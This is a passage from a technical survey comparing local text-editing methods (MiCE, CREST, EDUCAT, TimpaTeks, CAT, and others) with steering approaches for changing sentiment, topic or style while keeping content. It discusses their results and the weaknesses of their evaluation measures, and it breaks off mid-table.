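They set λ to 1 and deleted every phrase of up to four words whose salience was above a threshold, which was 15 for Yelp business reviews. Suppose "disappointed" occurs 600 times in negative reviews and 20 times in positive ones. Its salience is 601/21 ≈ 29, so the program deletes it. If "service" occurs 9,000 times in negative reviews and 10,000 times in positive ones, its salience is 0.9 and it stays. Adding λ to both counts makes the program less likely to delete a phrase because of a few occurrences, but it also makes the program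 miss rare phrases that do signal sentiment. A phrase that occurs ten times in negative reviews and never in positive ones scores only 11, so it stays too.

Li and colleagues tested whether a few words carry the attribute by paying people to reverse the sentiment of Yelp sentences. Excluding function words such as "the", people changed 72 per cent of the words that the program marked as sentiment and kept 61 per cent of those it treated as content. In a sample of 50 disagreements, most of the content words that people changed were unimportant, such as "whole" in "whole experience", and only 12 per cent were sentiment words that the program had missed.

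A word's count-based salience is the same in every sentence, so "disappointed" scores as high in "I was not disappointed" as in "I was disappointed". Gradients depend on context. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, run a classifier on the text, compute the gradient of its score with respect to each token's input vector, and add up the absolute values of that gradient's components. If the gradient is (0.6, −0.9) for "disappointed" and (0.1, 0.2) for "service", the totals are 1.5 and 0.3, and the program masks "disappointed" first. This finds the words the classifier is most sensitive to, which may not be the words a person would pick.

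*LEWIS* (Reid and Zhong, 2021) uses a classifier's attention weights instead. It takes the largest weight that any part of the second-to-last layer gives each token, then masks the tokens whose weight is at or above the average. "I had a great time at the theatre" becomes "I ___ at the theatre". Suppose the weights in the complaint are 0.8 for "disappointed", 0.3 for "very", 0.2 for "service" and 0.1 for each of the other four words. The average is 0.24, so "very disappointed" is masked and "service" stays. If "service" had a weight of 0.3, the average would be 0.26 and "service" would be masked too. The rule masks at least one token in every text, even a text without the attribute.

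### Choosing what to write

Li and colleagues use retrieval to help fill the gap. Their program searches the texts with the target attribute for one whose content resembles what is left of the source. The remaining words are a useful guide because, after "The chicken was", a negative review is more likely to continue with "bland" than with "rude".

The paper compares four ways to finish the sentence. The first returns the retrieved sentence unchanged. The second moves the retrieved sentence's sentiment phrases into the gaps in the original. The third gives the original's remaining words and the target label to a small neural network, which writes a new sentence. The fourth does the same but replaces the label with the retrieved phrases. Workers rated 400 Yelp outputs per method from 1 to 5 on three criteria, and a rewrite succeeded if it scored at least 4 on all three.

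| Method | Grammar | Content kept | Sentiment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sentence | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Retrieved phrases in the gaps | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 21% |
| Network, target label | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 24% |
| Network, retrieved phrases | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 29% |
| Human rewrite | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 75% |

Putting phrases directly into the gaps kept the most content, but the phrases often didn't fit. A complaint about "slow and lazy service" became "we got some the service is always great". The networks rewrite the whole sentence, so they can make the phrases fit, but they can also change words outside the gaps. One of them turned the same complaint into "great and quick service", while the other inserted "very nice place to" before "sit down".

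A masked language model such as BERT avoids this problem. It predicts a missing word from the text on both sides, so "with the service" helps determine what can follow "I am very". But "disappointed" fits the gap as well as "pleased", so the context alone does not determine the sentiment. The program can generate several candidates and use a classifier to choose one, or it can use a model that takes the target label as an additional input and draws from p(fill | remaining text, label) instead of p(fill | remaining text).

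LEWIS trains a separate gap-filling model on each style. Given "I ___ at the theatre", one model produces "I saw a fantastic movie today at the theatre" and the other produces "I got ripped off today at the theatre". Reid and Zhong keep only the pairs that a classifier assigns to the intended styles, and train an editor on them. The editor's tagger marks each source token to keep, replace or delete, and decides whether to insert something before it. BART then fills the gaps, using both the original sentence and the edited template as input. To turn "the worst ribs I've ever had!" into "probably the best ribs ever!", the editor inserts one word, replaces one and deletes two.

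The invented pairs differ in more than sentiment, since being ripped off is not the opposite of seeing a film, but the editor trained on them still kept more of the source than direct filling of the template did. On Yelp, the editor had a BLEU score of 58.5 against the source, and 93.1 per cent of its rewrites had the intended sentiment. The figures for direct filling were 42.9 and 90.3 per cent. LaserTagger, an earlier editor, scored 71.8 for overlap with the source when trained on the same pairs, but only 59.8 per cent of its rewrites had the intended sentiment.

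### MiCE: searching for a small edit

MiCE combines gradients with label-conditioned filling, and adds a search for the smallest edit that works. Ross and colleagues designed it to explain classifiers.

The first stage trains the editor, a version of the text-to-text model T5. The program masks between 20 and 55 per cent of each training text, choosing the tokens with the largest gradients, and puts the text's label in front. The editor learns to restore the missing words, and so learns which words go with which label.

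The second stage edits a new text:

1. The program puts the target label in front of the source and masks a share of its tokens, again those with the largest gradients.
2. The editor writes 15 versions of the missing words.
3. The classifier scores every version for the target label.
4. A binary search with four levels, between 0 and 55 per cent, adjusts the share of masked tokens.
5. If no version has changed the label, the program keeps the three best and starts another round from them, up to three rounds in all.

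A binary search halves the range at each level. It would first try 27.5 per cent of the words. If the label changes, it tries 13.75 per cent, and if that fails, about 20.6 per cent. In a 200-word review, these are about 55, 28 and 41 words. In the seven-word complaint, 27.5 per cent is about two words, perhaps "very disappointed", and 13.75 per cent is about one. If replacing "disappointed" with "pleased" changes the label, the search has found the one-word edit.

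The search relies on the assumption that masking more words makes the label easier to change. This is usually reasonable, but the fills are random samples, so masking a small share of the words can fail by chance. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE does not guarantee a minimal edit, because part of the edit might have been enough to change the label.

The experiments with MiCE used film reviews, newsgroup posts and multiple-choice reading questions. Edit size is the number of word edits divided by the number of words in the source. For comparison, other editors were trained on randomly chosen masks.

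| Task | Flip rate | Edit size | Flip rate, random masks | Edit size, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | 100% | 17.3% | 100% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup posts, topic | 99.2% | 26.1% | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| Reading questions, answer | 91.5% | 33.1% | 79.9% | 44.0% |

The label mattered as much as the choice of words. On film reviews, the edit size was 17.3 per cent with labels in both stages, 32.7 or 36.2 per cent with labels in only one, and 36.9 per cent with none. The flip rate stayed above 99 per cent throughout because the search masked more words until an edit worked.

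On 76 reviews where a human edit also changed the classifier's label, MiCE changed 17.9 per cent of the words, only slightly more than the 14.9 per cent that people changed. But MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that people had changed, so several quite different small edits can change the same text's label.

Some of those edits change the label for the wrong reason. One review praised a film's characters and acting and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the rating to "4/10", and the classifier switched to negative although the review was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews where MiCE had changed at most 5 per cent of the words, and found that ratings were among the tokens it removed and inserted unusually often. This helps explain how the classifier works, but someone who wanted a negative review would not accept the result.

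The search also takes a lot of computation. Each round after the first needs up to 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 generated texts and as many classifier runs. An average film review took about 15 seconds.

### CREST: learning the mask

In CREST, Treviso and colleagues replace MiCE's gradients and search with a rationalizer, a classifier in which one part selects a small number of words and another predicts the label from those words alone. To do well, the first part has to learn which words matter. CREST then masks those words, and a T5 editor fills in the blanks with the target label placed before the text, as in MiCE.

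The user sets a budget B, and the rationalizer selects at most B · n of the n tokens, rounded up. Selecting them takes one pass through the network instead of a search. But the budget doesn't adapt to the text. At 30 per cent, CREST can select up to three words of the complaint, although one is enough.

Treviso and colleagues compared CREST with modified versions of MiCE on film reviews. They gave MiCE a different classifier, turned off its filter for failed edits, and judged all the results with a separate classifier.

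| Method | Intended label | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 93.4% | 0.14 |
| MiCE, binary search | 72.1% | 0.20 |
| MiCE, 30% masked | 76.8% | 0.39 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8% | 0.33 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.2% | 0.65 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2% | 0.66 |

The 72.1 per cent is not comparable with the 100 per cent that Ross and colleagues reported, because the method and the judge were both different. In this table, CREST had to change about two thirds of the text to match the success rate of people who changed a seventh of it. Discarding the rewrites that CREST's own classifier rejected raised its success rate from 75.8 to 86.4 per cent at the smaller budget, but left some texts with no rewrite.

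### EDUCAT: one small edit at a time

MiCE and CREST mask all the chosen words together. EDUCAT, from Chen and colleagues, changes one token at a time, accepting or rejecting each change. Like DELOREAN, it rewrites story endings to fit an altered opening. In one story, Kelly finally beats a Mario game and is happy. If the new opening says she never beat it, "finally" and "happy" have to change, but she can still play every level up to the last.

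To find the words that conflict with the new opening, EDUCAT compares two probabilities from GPT-2 for each token yᵢ of the ending:

conflict(yᵢ) = softmax( P(yᵢ | old opening, earlier words) / P(yᵢ | new opening, earlier words) )

The ratio is large if the token was likely after the old opening but is unlikely after the new one. The same calculation works for the complaint if its opening changes from "The staff ignored us" to "The staff were wonderful". If the probability of "disappointed" falls from 0.04 to 0.01, its ratio is 4. If the other six words each have a ratio of 1, the conflict score is 0.77 for "disappointed" and 0.04 for each of the others.

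Having chosen a position, the program proposes one of three edits with equal probability:

- **Replace:** A masked language model, RoBERTa, suggests 100 candidates for the position, and the program samples one.
- **Delete:** The program removes the token.
- **Insert:** The program adds a mask and fills it in the same way as a replacement.

It accepts the proposed ending y′ in place of the current ending y with probability

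α = min{ 1, [π(y′) / π(y)]^(1/T) · g(y | y′) / g(y′ | y) }

Here π is an ending's score, the product of its fluency and its coherence with the change. The ending's probability after the new opening measures fluency, and the ratio of that probability to its probability after the old opening measures coherence. If an edit makes the ending four times as likely after the new opening and half as likely after the old one, fluency rises by a factor of 4 and coherence by a factor of 8, so π rises by a factor of 32.

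The g terms correct for edits that are easier to propose than to reverse. Deleting a word is simple, but restoring it requires picking that exact word from the candidates, so the rule accepts deletions less often than it would based on their scores alone.

The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 5 per cent every five steps. If the g terms cancel out, the program initially accepts 50 per cent of edits that halve π, but only about 15 per cent by the end of the 100 steps. Accepting some bad edits early lets the program reach endings that need several changes before they make sense.

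EDUCAT stays close to the original ending because it starts from that ending, makes at most 100 single-token changes and concentrates on words in conflict, although neither part of π measures distance from the original. The conflict score helped modestly. Removing it lowered the BLEU score against human-written endings from 44.1 to 41.0.

### Models that revise their own text

Since 2025, researchers have built language models that can change words they have already generated. Most are masked diffusion models. According to *Targeted Remasking* (2026), these models start from a sequence of masks, predict all the missing tokens at once, keep the predictions with the highest confidence, and repeat. Because they use the text on both sides of a gap, they can fill several gaps in an existing text without rewriting the rest.

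In the basic version, a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction in models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. It fills a mask when the model's best candidate passes one confidence threshold, and replaces an existing token when a different candidate passes another. This is meant to speed up generation, because the model can draft many tokens at once and correct them later. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) turns doubtful tokens back into masks instead of replacing them directly. *LED* (2026) trains a model on drafts that contain both right and wrong tokens, so that it learns which ones to keep.

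A model that can only replace tokens handles missing words badly. If the draft is "I am pleased with the service" and "very" is missing before "pleased", the model has to rewrite everything after "am", because each of those words is one position too early. In *Beyond Replacement*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) added insertion and deletion to the smaller LLaDA2.1 model. At any position, the model can output a marker that deletes the token or inserts a new mask before it. For training, they align a draft with the correct text using the longest common subsequence (the longest series of tokens that occurs in both in the same order) and derive the necessary edits from the remaining tokens.

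Letting the model insert and delete text raised its average score over twelve benchmarks from 54.9 to 57.1. When the model had to fill a whole block of text at once and then repair it, the score rose from 27.5 to 47.2. Inserting and deleting therefore help most when a draft contains many errors.

*Edit Flows* (Havasi, Karrer and colleagues, 2025) generates text using only insertions, deletions and substitutions. The model assigns a rate to every possible edit, and in a short time step h, an edit with rate λ happens with probability h · λ. For example, a substitution with a rate of 2 has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a step of 0.01. The trained model tended to use few edits, even when its training examples deleted the entire starting text and inserted a new one.

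That tendency would suit rewriting, but Havasi and colleagues started from empty or random sequences, not from existing text. The diffusion models above likewise correct their own drafts. A model that replaces any word when it assigns a much higher probability to another could easily change an unusual name or detail that the user wanted to keep.

### Applying masked diffusion to a source text

Diandaru, Elshabrawy and colleagues (2026), in *TimpaTeks*, use a masked diffusion model to edit an existing text without training it further. Their way of choosing words resembles EDUCAT's conflict score. An ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-32B, computes the probability of each source word under a neutral instruction and under an instruction for the target, such as being a generous film critic. The change is

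Δ = log P(word | target instruction) − log P(word | neutral instruction)

If Δ is negative, the word fits the target less well. The program masks it with probability

p = tanh( max(0, −Δ − 0.1) / 0.5 )

The tanh function keeps the result below 1, and the 0.1 lets small changes pass. The table uses invented probabilities for three words of the complaint.

| Word | Neutral | Target | Δ | Chance of masking |
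|---|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed | 0.020 | 0.005 | −1.39 | 99% |
| very | 0.100 | 0.080 | −0.22 | 24% |
| service | 0.300 | 0.270 | −0.11 | 1% |

LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model, then fills the masks while following the target instruction. All other words stay exactly as they were.

The method successfully turned sentences about cats into sentences about dogs, or the reverse, in 81.5 per cent of cases. Masking every word whose Δ fell below the margin, instead of sampling, raised this to 87.5 per cent. Prompting a model to rewrite the whole text reached the target more reliably in all the tasks, but often lost some content or structure.

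Diandaru and colleagues also built an activation-steering version, which uses steering vectors both to choose the words and to replace them. In one task, each method rewrote scientific explanations for a young child, a high-school student and an expert, and a language model then sorted the three results by difficulty. The average error was 0.28 places for the best version of TimpaTeks and 0.92 for a steered version, compared with 0.89 for guessing. The steered version preserved its sources well, but 43 per cent of its outputs were exact copies. Because the steered version changed both steps at once, the experiment cannot show whether steering failed at choosing the words or at replacing them.

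### Too few words, too many, or no particular words

Every method in this section has a setting that controls how much of the text it changes. The complaint shows what happens at either extreme.

| Text with masks | Possible result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| I am very disappointed with ___ service | I am very disappointed with this service | Still negative |
| I am very ___ with the service | I am very pleased with the service | None |
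| I am very ___ | I am very happy to be home | The service is gone |

The right setting varies between texts. A longer complaint might add that the waiter was rude and the soup was cold. Masking only "disappointed" would leave a review that contradicts itself. Masking "cold" as well would make the review consistent but also change a fact about the soup.

TimpaTeks more often changed too little. Diandaru and colleagues examined 100 apparent failures from the film reviews and the animal sentences. In half of them, the program had masked too few words. In another 42 per cent, it had changed the main word but not its surroundings, which could leave a cat guiding a blind owner. The remaining 8 per cent had drifted to a different meaning. They argue that an incomplete change is easier to notice and repair than an invented one. But a sample of failures cannot show how often the successful rewrites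 lost content. In one of their examples of a successful edit, praise for a film's "shakespearian language" became a complaint about "the music and the language". This reversed the sentiment, but it also added a mention of music and removed the reference to Shakespeare.

The method also keeps the text the same length, so it is unsuitable for changes that need a longer explanation or a different order. Even within that limit, changing some attributes requires masking much of the text. The most accurate version of TimpaTeks masked 57 per cent of the tokens to adapt the scientific explanations to their readers.

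An ironic sentence may have no suitable words to mask. "What a treat to wait an hour for cold soup" is a complaint, but its most obvious sentiment word is positive. Replacing "treat" with "pain" removes the irony and leaves the complaint. Turning the sentence into sincere praise would mean changing the wait or the soup, which are the content.

An author's voice can be just as hard to locate. Suppose a passage contains 40 words that are each 1.2 times as common in one author's work as in another's. If the words are independent clues, together they favour the first author by 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,500 to 1. Yet no single word comes near 5, the lowest salience threshold that Li and colleagues used. Sentence length, word order and the choice of details are further clues that a list of words cannot capture.

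Researchers mostly tested these methods on sentiment, politeness, topics and altered stories, so the results do not show how well they would handle irony or an author's voice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attributes and content do not always separate along phrase boundaries, and cite research on formality as an example. To change such attributes, a program would have to mask most of the text, leaving few original words to preserve the content.

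## Which approach keeps more of the source, and at what cost?

In most published comparisons, local editing keeps more of the source than steering does. The direct comparisons date from 2021 and 2022 and use GPT-2 and other models of its generation. Several put one side at a disadvantage, because some steered models were given almost none of the source and some local editors had nothing directing them to change the attribute. Local editors guided by a classifier changed the label more often than steered models did and still kept more of the text.

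### GYC against PPLM and random word substitution

Madaan and colleagues tested GYC on DBpedia encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes, AG News items in four, and Yelp reviews in two. They compared it with PPLM and two programs that replace a single word. One hides a random word after the first two words and uses BERT to fill the gap. The other, from the software-testing tool Checklist, skips the first three words and uses RoBERTa. Similarity in the table is the cosine between the sentence vectors of the source and the rewrite.

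| Method | Similarity, DBpedia | AG News | Yelp | Label flips, DBpedia | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 75% | 42% | 36% |
| GYC | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 72% | 43% | 70% |
| BERT substitution | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 30% | 38% | 11% |
| Checklist substitution | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 24% | 27% | 4% |

The methods rank in the same order for how well they preserve grammatical structure. On Yelp, the average tree-edit distance from the source was 4.00 for PPLM, 2.69 for GYC, 1.40 for BERT and 0.72 for Checklist.

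PPLM received only the first two words of each source, such as "The return", and had to generate the rest. No program could reliably reproduce a review's content from so little text, so the low similarity is weak evidence about steering. PPLM also used a word list instead of a sentiment classifier, and Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that it had no signal to flip the label on Yelp.

The substitution programs were given the whole source, but they had no signal to flip the label either. In "I am very disappointed with the service", the BERT program would hide one of the last five words at random, so it would hide "disappointed" one time in five. If half of its replacements for it were positive, it would flip the label 10 per cent of the time, close to the 11 per cent it achieved on Yelp. The low flip rates therefore reflect random editing, and a program that looks for the decisive word could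 do much better.

Of the four methods, only GYC had both the full source and a target label. The outputs for three Yelp sentences show how much this matters.

| Source | PPLM | GYC | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return policy here is ridiculous | The return of a legendary, but rarely | The return policy here is simple | The return fee here is ridiculous |
| It is extremely inconvenient | It is very hard to tell | It is exceedingly easy | It is not inconvenient |
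| You should give this place zero stars | You should read it. This is an extremely | You should be able to give stars | You should give this game zero stars |

GYC's first rewrite succeeds with a one-word change. Its second also replaces "extremely" with "exceedingly", which the new sentiment does not require, and its third no longer mentions the place being reviewed. Checklist changes the right word only in the second sentence.

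The flip rates on the topic collections should be compared with those of a baseline program that ignores the source and returns a random text from the same collection. With classes of equal size, that text would belong to a different class from the source 93 per cent of the time on DBpedia and 75 per cent on AG News. On Yelp, which has 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences, the figure would be about 49 per cent. PPLM is below this baseline on all three collections, and GYC exceeds it only on Yelp. A high flip rate on DBpedia is therefore meaningful only if the text also stays close to its source.

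Thirty annotators also rated 600 outputs for grammar, plausibility, fluency, sentiment change and content. They gave GYC better ratings on all five, but compared it only with the adversarial attack that produced "very witty with the service", not with PPLM or the substitution programs.

### A local editor with the same goal

Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, removed the largest flaw in that comparison by testing GYC against CAT, a local editor designed to change the label. CAT masks the source words that most influence a classifier. BERT then fills the gaps or adds words beside them, and CAT keeps the candidates that best combine a new label, natural wording and few edits. It also uses classifiers for subtopics such as medicine and politics, and favors edits that clearly change a few of these subtopics.

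The researchers ran both methods on 500 texts from each collection, with a classifier of the design used in the GYC paper.

| Collection | Method | Label changed | Edit distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | GYC | 42% | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| AG News | CAT | 100% | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Yelp | GYC | 70% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Yelp | CAT | 100% | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| DBpedia | GYC | 72% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
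| DBpedia | CAT | 100% | 0.16 | 0.89 |

CAT did better on every measure in the table, and its rewrites were also closer to the sources in fluency, as measured with GPT-2. GYC's similarity scores and flip rates nearly match those in its own paper, so a faulty rerun is unlikely. GYC produced no valid rewrites on a fourth collection, made up of sentence pairs, possibly because the texts were longer.

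Yelp gives the fairest comparison because it has only two classes, so both methods have the same target. With four or 14 classes, CAT has an easier task, since it may move a text to any other class while GYC must move it to the one the user chooses. Even without that advantage on Yelp, CAT changed the label more often than GYC, with about half as many edits.

The perfect flip rate overstates CAT's success, because CAT searches for edits that change the prediction of the same classifier used to evaluate the result. In "the pizza sauce is also way too sweet", it replaced "sauce" with "heaven", which changed the predicted label to positive although the reviewer is still complaining. In a headline about a file-swapping decision, it replaced "File" with "Salary", which changed the label from technology to sport. These edits preserve the source well, but a person who wanted the new label would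 reject them.

GYC fails differently. It turned a headline about film studios suing "illegal film file traders" into "Movie Studios to sue juveniles psychiatrically", while CAT only replaced "file" with "tax". Chemmengath and colleagues observe that GYC tends to change the end of a sentence, which fits the fact that it writes from left to right and cannot return to an earlier word.

Local editing was also faster. After adjusting for input length, the researchers measured an average of 10.69 seconds for GYC, 2.37 for CAT and 1.17 for MiCE on the same kind of processor, though they timed only ten rewrites per method. The MiCE figure excludes the time spent training its editor, a step CAT does not need.

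### CASPer's table

Madaan, Bedathur and Saha compared CASPer, which steers a copying model, with PPLM, word substitution and Polyjuice. Polyjuice is a version of GPT-2 trained on texts paired with edited versions, and it lets the user specify a type of edit, such as negation. The researchers used Yelp reviews and longer IMDB film reviews as source texts.

| Method | Similarity, Yelp | Similarity, IMDB | BLEU-4 with source, Yelp | BLEU-4 with source, IMDB |
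|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa substitution | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Checklist substitution | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Polyjuice | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CASPer | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Madaan, Bedathur and Saha treat a low BLEU-4 score as a merit, which they call diversity. They define diversity as how much the generated samples differ from each other, but they measure it by comparing each sample with the source. An exact copy therefore scores worst and an unrelated sentence scores nearly best, so PPLM gets the highest score. They concede that PPLM's diversity is not directly comparable, because PPLM is not designed to preserve anything. Wang and colleagues define diversity as the average distance between several rewrites of one source, which would avoid the problem.

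If the goal is to keep the source, the rankings in the two BLEU columns are reversed. By that measure, CASPer keeps far more of the source than PPLM but less than Polyjuice and both substitution programs. The similarity scores give the same order, although CASPer and Polyjuice score almost the same on Yelp.

The similarity values are hard to interpret, so only their order is informative. The RoBERTa program's rewrites have a BLEU-4 score of 0.90 with their sources but a similarity of only 0.30. In the GYC paper, similar one-word substitutions had similarities between 0.83 and 0.90, although the GYC and CASPer papers cite the same work for their sentence encoder. The CASPer paper does not explain the difference.

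It is also unclear what CASPer gained in return. It had the lowest perplexity on both collections, 3.44 on Yelp and 2.80 on IMDB, which suggests that its text is more fluent, or only more predictable. These values are probably logarithms, in which case 3.44 corresponds to an ordinary perplexity of about 31, compared with 44 for Checklist. The table does not include label-flip rates, so it does not show how often any of the methods achieved the requested sentiment.

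The paper offers an indirect test. The researchers had CASPer add place names to reviews, gave each new review the sentiment label of its source, and trained a sentiment classifier on both the original and the new reviews. Accuracy rose from 89.9 to 92.0 per cent on Yelp and from 90.1 to 91.2 on IMDB. If the rewriting had often reversed the sentiment, the wrong labels would probably have hurt the classifier. But the researchers did not repeat the test with another method's rewrites, so the gain does not show that CASPer's were better.

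### EDUCAT against DELOREAN

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of adapting the end of a story to a changed opening. DELOREAN drafts a new ending and makes it more like the old one, while EDUCAT edits the old ending word by word. DELOREAN adjusts GPT-2's logits without changing its hidden activations, so the comparison applies to gradient-guided redrafting in general and only indirectly to activation steering.

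The researchers used two main automatic measures. BLEU compares each ending with three that people wrote for the same changed opening. Those people made small edits to the original ending, so an ending close to it usually scores well too. EntScore is a RoBERTa classifier that estimates whether an ending follows from the new opening. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here.

| Ending written by | BLEU | EntScore | Harmonic mean |
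|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, without the old ending | 1.39 | 54.21 | 2.71 |
| DELOREAN | 23.89 | 51.40 | 32.62 |
| EDUCAT | 44.05 | 32.28 | 37.26 |
| GPT-2 trained to reconstruct stories | 76.37 | 18.00 | 29.13 |
| A person | 64.76 | 80.56 | 71.80 |

EDUCAT stays much closer to the human endings, but DELOREAN scores higher for coherence. The reconstruction model, which mostly paraphrases the old ending, scores higher on BLEU than a person does. BLEU therefore cannot measure quality here, because a program can score higher by leaving in words that the new opening contradicts.

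Three graduate students then judged endings for 100 randomly chosen stories without knowing which program had written them. The majority decided each case.

| Criterion | EDUCAT better | Tie | DELOREAN better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edits | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Coherence | 45% | 32% | 23% |

The students agreed with the result on minimal edits but contradicted the one on coherence. Of the 68 stories where they had a preference, they found EDUCAT more coherent in 45. If neither program were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time. Agreement between the students was only fair, with a kappa of 0.345, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

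Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the contradiction. First, EntScore was trained on a simple classification task, and its score depends mainly on the changed sentence, while readers also notice whether an ending fits the rest of the story. Second, readers fill in missing links between events, so a small edit in the right place can be enough to make an ending seem logical to them.

Plain GPT-2's score supports the first reason. GPT-2 has the highest EntScore of any program in the table, even though it was not given the old ending. A fluent continuation of the new opening is evidently enough for a high score, and DELOREAN's endings are closer to such a continuation than EDUCAT's.

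EntScore's training may add to the effect. Each training story supplied the old and new openings with their own endings as two examples of a match, and the same openings with the endings swapped as two examples of a contradiction. The classifier therefore learned to reject old endings after new openings, and an EDUCAT ending still contains most of the old one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people's endings also keep much of the original and score 80.56. EDUCAT must often have missed words that needed to change. The students also found the human ending more coherent than EDUCAT's in 64 per cent of cases and less coherent in 12 per cent.

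EntScore correlated more strongly with human ratings of coherence than BLEU did (0.47 versus 0.26). At that level of correlation, EntScore could still rank two programs in the opposite order from human raters.

Chen and colleagues rank the programs by the harmonic mean of BLEU and EntScore:

harmonic mean = 2 · BLEU · EntScore / (BLEU + EntScore)

The size of EDUCAT's lead over DELOREAN depends on the choice of average. The harmonic mean gives EDUCAT 37.26 and DELOREAN 32.62, while an ordinary average would give 38.2 and 37.6, almost a tie. The harmonic mean favours the program whose two scores are more equal, which is reasonable if both qualities are necessary. It also had the highest correlation with the human coherence ratings, at 0.50.

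Another experiment suggests that local editing doesn't have to lose so much coherence. When EDUCAT used a smaller version of EntScore to decide which edits to accept, its EntScore rose from 32.28 to 42.03, while its BLEU score fell only from 44.05 to 43.65. The EntScore gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the scorer used to choose the edits and the one used to evaluate them were trained on the same stories.

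### What the measures reward

*Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) plots every system, including a baseline that copies the source, by strength of style and preservation of meaning. Copying was always on the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one measure without scoring lower on the other. Returning an example of the target style in place of the source was always on the frontier too, so a system can be there without being useful.

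A method can keep much of the source because it changes too little, which is harder to notice than outright copying. *MUtE* (2026) compares several ways of changing the gender in short biographies by editing a text's embedding and converting it back into words. On 628 texts of under 32 tokens, ordinary linear steering kept more of the source's word sequences than the paper's own method, but changed the gender much less often. The paper concludes that much of the overlap came from changing too little. GYC's results on three collections fit this pattern, since its outputs were most similar to the source on AG News, where it flipped the fewest labels.

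Averages can also hide complete failure. Suppose a program copies 50 of 100 complaints and replaces the other 50 with unrelated praise. No complaint has become a favourable version of itself, but if the copies have a similarity of 1.00 and the praise 0.20, the average similarity is 0.60 and the flip rate is 50 per cent, which looks like moderate success. To detect this, a study has to count the rewrites that both get the target label and keep the content, as Li and colleagues did when they required a rating of at least 4 on all three criteria.

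Wang and colleagues warn that comparing filtered with unfiltered outputs biases the result. They point out that some methods often beat others on fluency because they use GPT-2 to discard ungrammatical sentences. A filter also affects the other two measures, label change and similarity to the source. Suppose 60 of 100 rewrites change the label, with an average similarity of 0.65, and the other 40 fail, with a similarity of 0.95 because they changed almost nothing.

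| Outputs counted | Label changed | Average similarity | Sources with a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60% | 0.77 | 100 |
| Only those that changed the label | 100% | 0.65 | 60 |

Both rows describe the same program, but filtering makes it look more effective and less faithful. Filtering also leaves some texts without a rewrite, as the last column shows, and papers seldom report that figure with the other scores. A filter is still useful to someone who doesn't need a rewrite of every text. A comparison of methods is fair if they all get the same filter and the study reports how many sources remain.

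*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) prompts a language model to rate how much content survives, from 1 to 5, ignoring any difference in sentiment. This is the right thing to measure because, unlike sentence similarity, it does not count the requested change as a loss. However, the model has to decide which differences are in sentiment and which are in content.

### Recent comparisons

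No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a local editor with a current model that rewrites whole texts under activation steering, using the same sources for both. Diandaru and colleagues come closest with two versions of TimpaTeks. One uses word probabilities to choose and replace words in a masked diffusion model, and the other uses steering vectors. Both versions leave unmasked words alone, so the experiment tests steering inside a local editor.

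Three variants of each version were tested, and a win was counted each time one was significantly better than a method outside its own family. Each family had 18 possible wins per measure, including wins over models that simply followed a prompt.

| Task | Reaching the target: probabilities, steering | Keeping the meaning: probabilities, steering | Keeping the structure: probabilities, steering |
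|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6, 3 | 13, 7 | 5, 6 |
| Cats and dogs | 8, 0 | 11, 14 | 5, 2 |
| Explanations for three audiences | 9, 0 | 2, 4 | 3, 12 |

The steered variants had fewer wins for reaching the target in all three tasks, and their results on preservation were mixed. Their largest lead over the probability version was in preserving the structure of the explanations, partly because one variant returned 43 per cent of its sources unchanged. Diandaru and colleagues also computed the structure scores from successful rewrites alone, which removes the credit for copying, and report that their conclusions still hold.

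They then inspected 100 steered explanations by hand. In 74 they found altered facts or lost content, such as changed scientific claims and missing conditions, and another 16 did not suit the intended reader. An exact copy cannot have altered facts, so these 100 cannot be typical of the variant in which 43 per cent of outputs were copies. Steering in this experiment therefore seems to have failed both by leaving text unchanged and by changing content it should have kept. The audit of the probability version found 8 per cent drift, but the two results are not comparable because that audit covered only apparent failures on other tasks.

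A better steering vector might have improved the results. The researchers averaged activations over all the tokens of their examples, but in tests by Ye and colleagues, such averages gave weaker vectors overall than activations taken just before the answer. The researchers also used only ten validation texts to choose the settings for both versions, which is few for a method with as many settings as steering.

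*Gumbel Machine* (2026) compares local editing with steering that changes the random noise in the sampling step rather than the activations. The task is to rewrite a student's work so that it would receive a different score. The local editor is a prompted model that finds the passages responsible for the score, changes them and puts the text back together.

| Method | Model | Similarity, CLASSE | Validity, CLASSE | Similarity, DREsS | Validity, DREsS |
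|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and replace | Haiku | 0.451 | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.441 |
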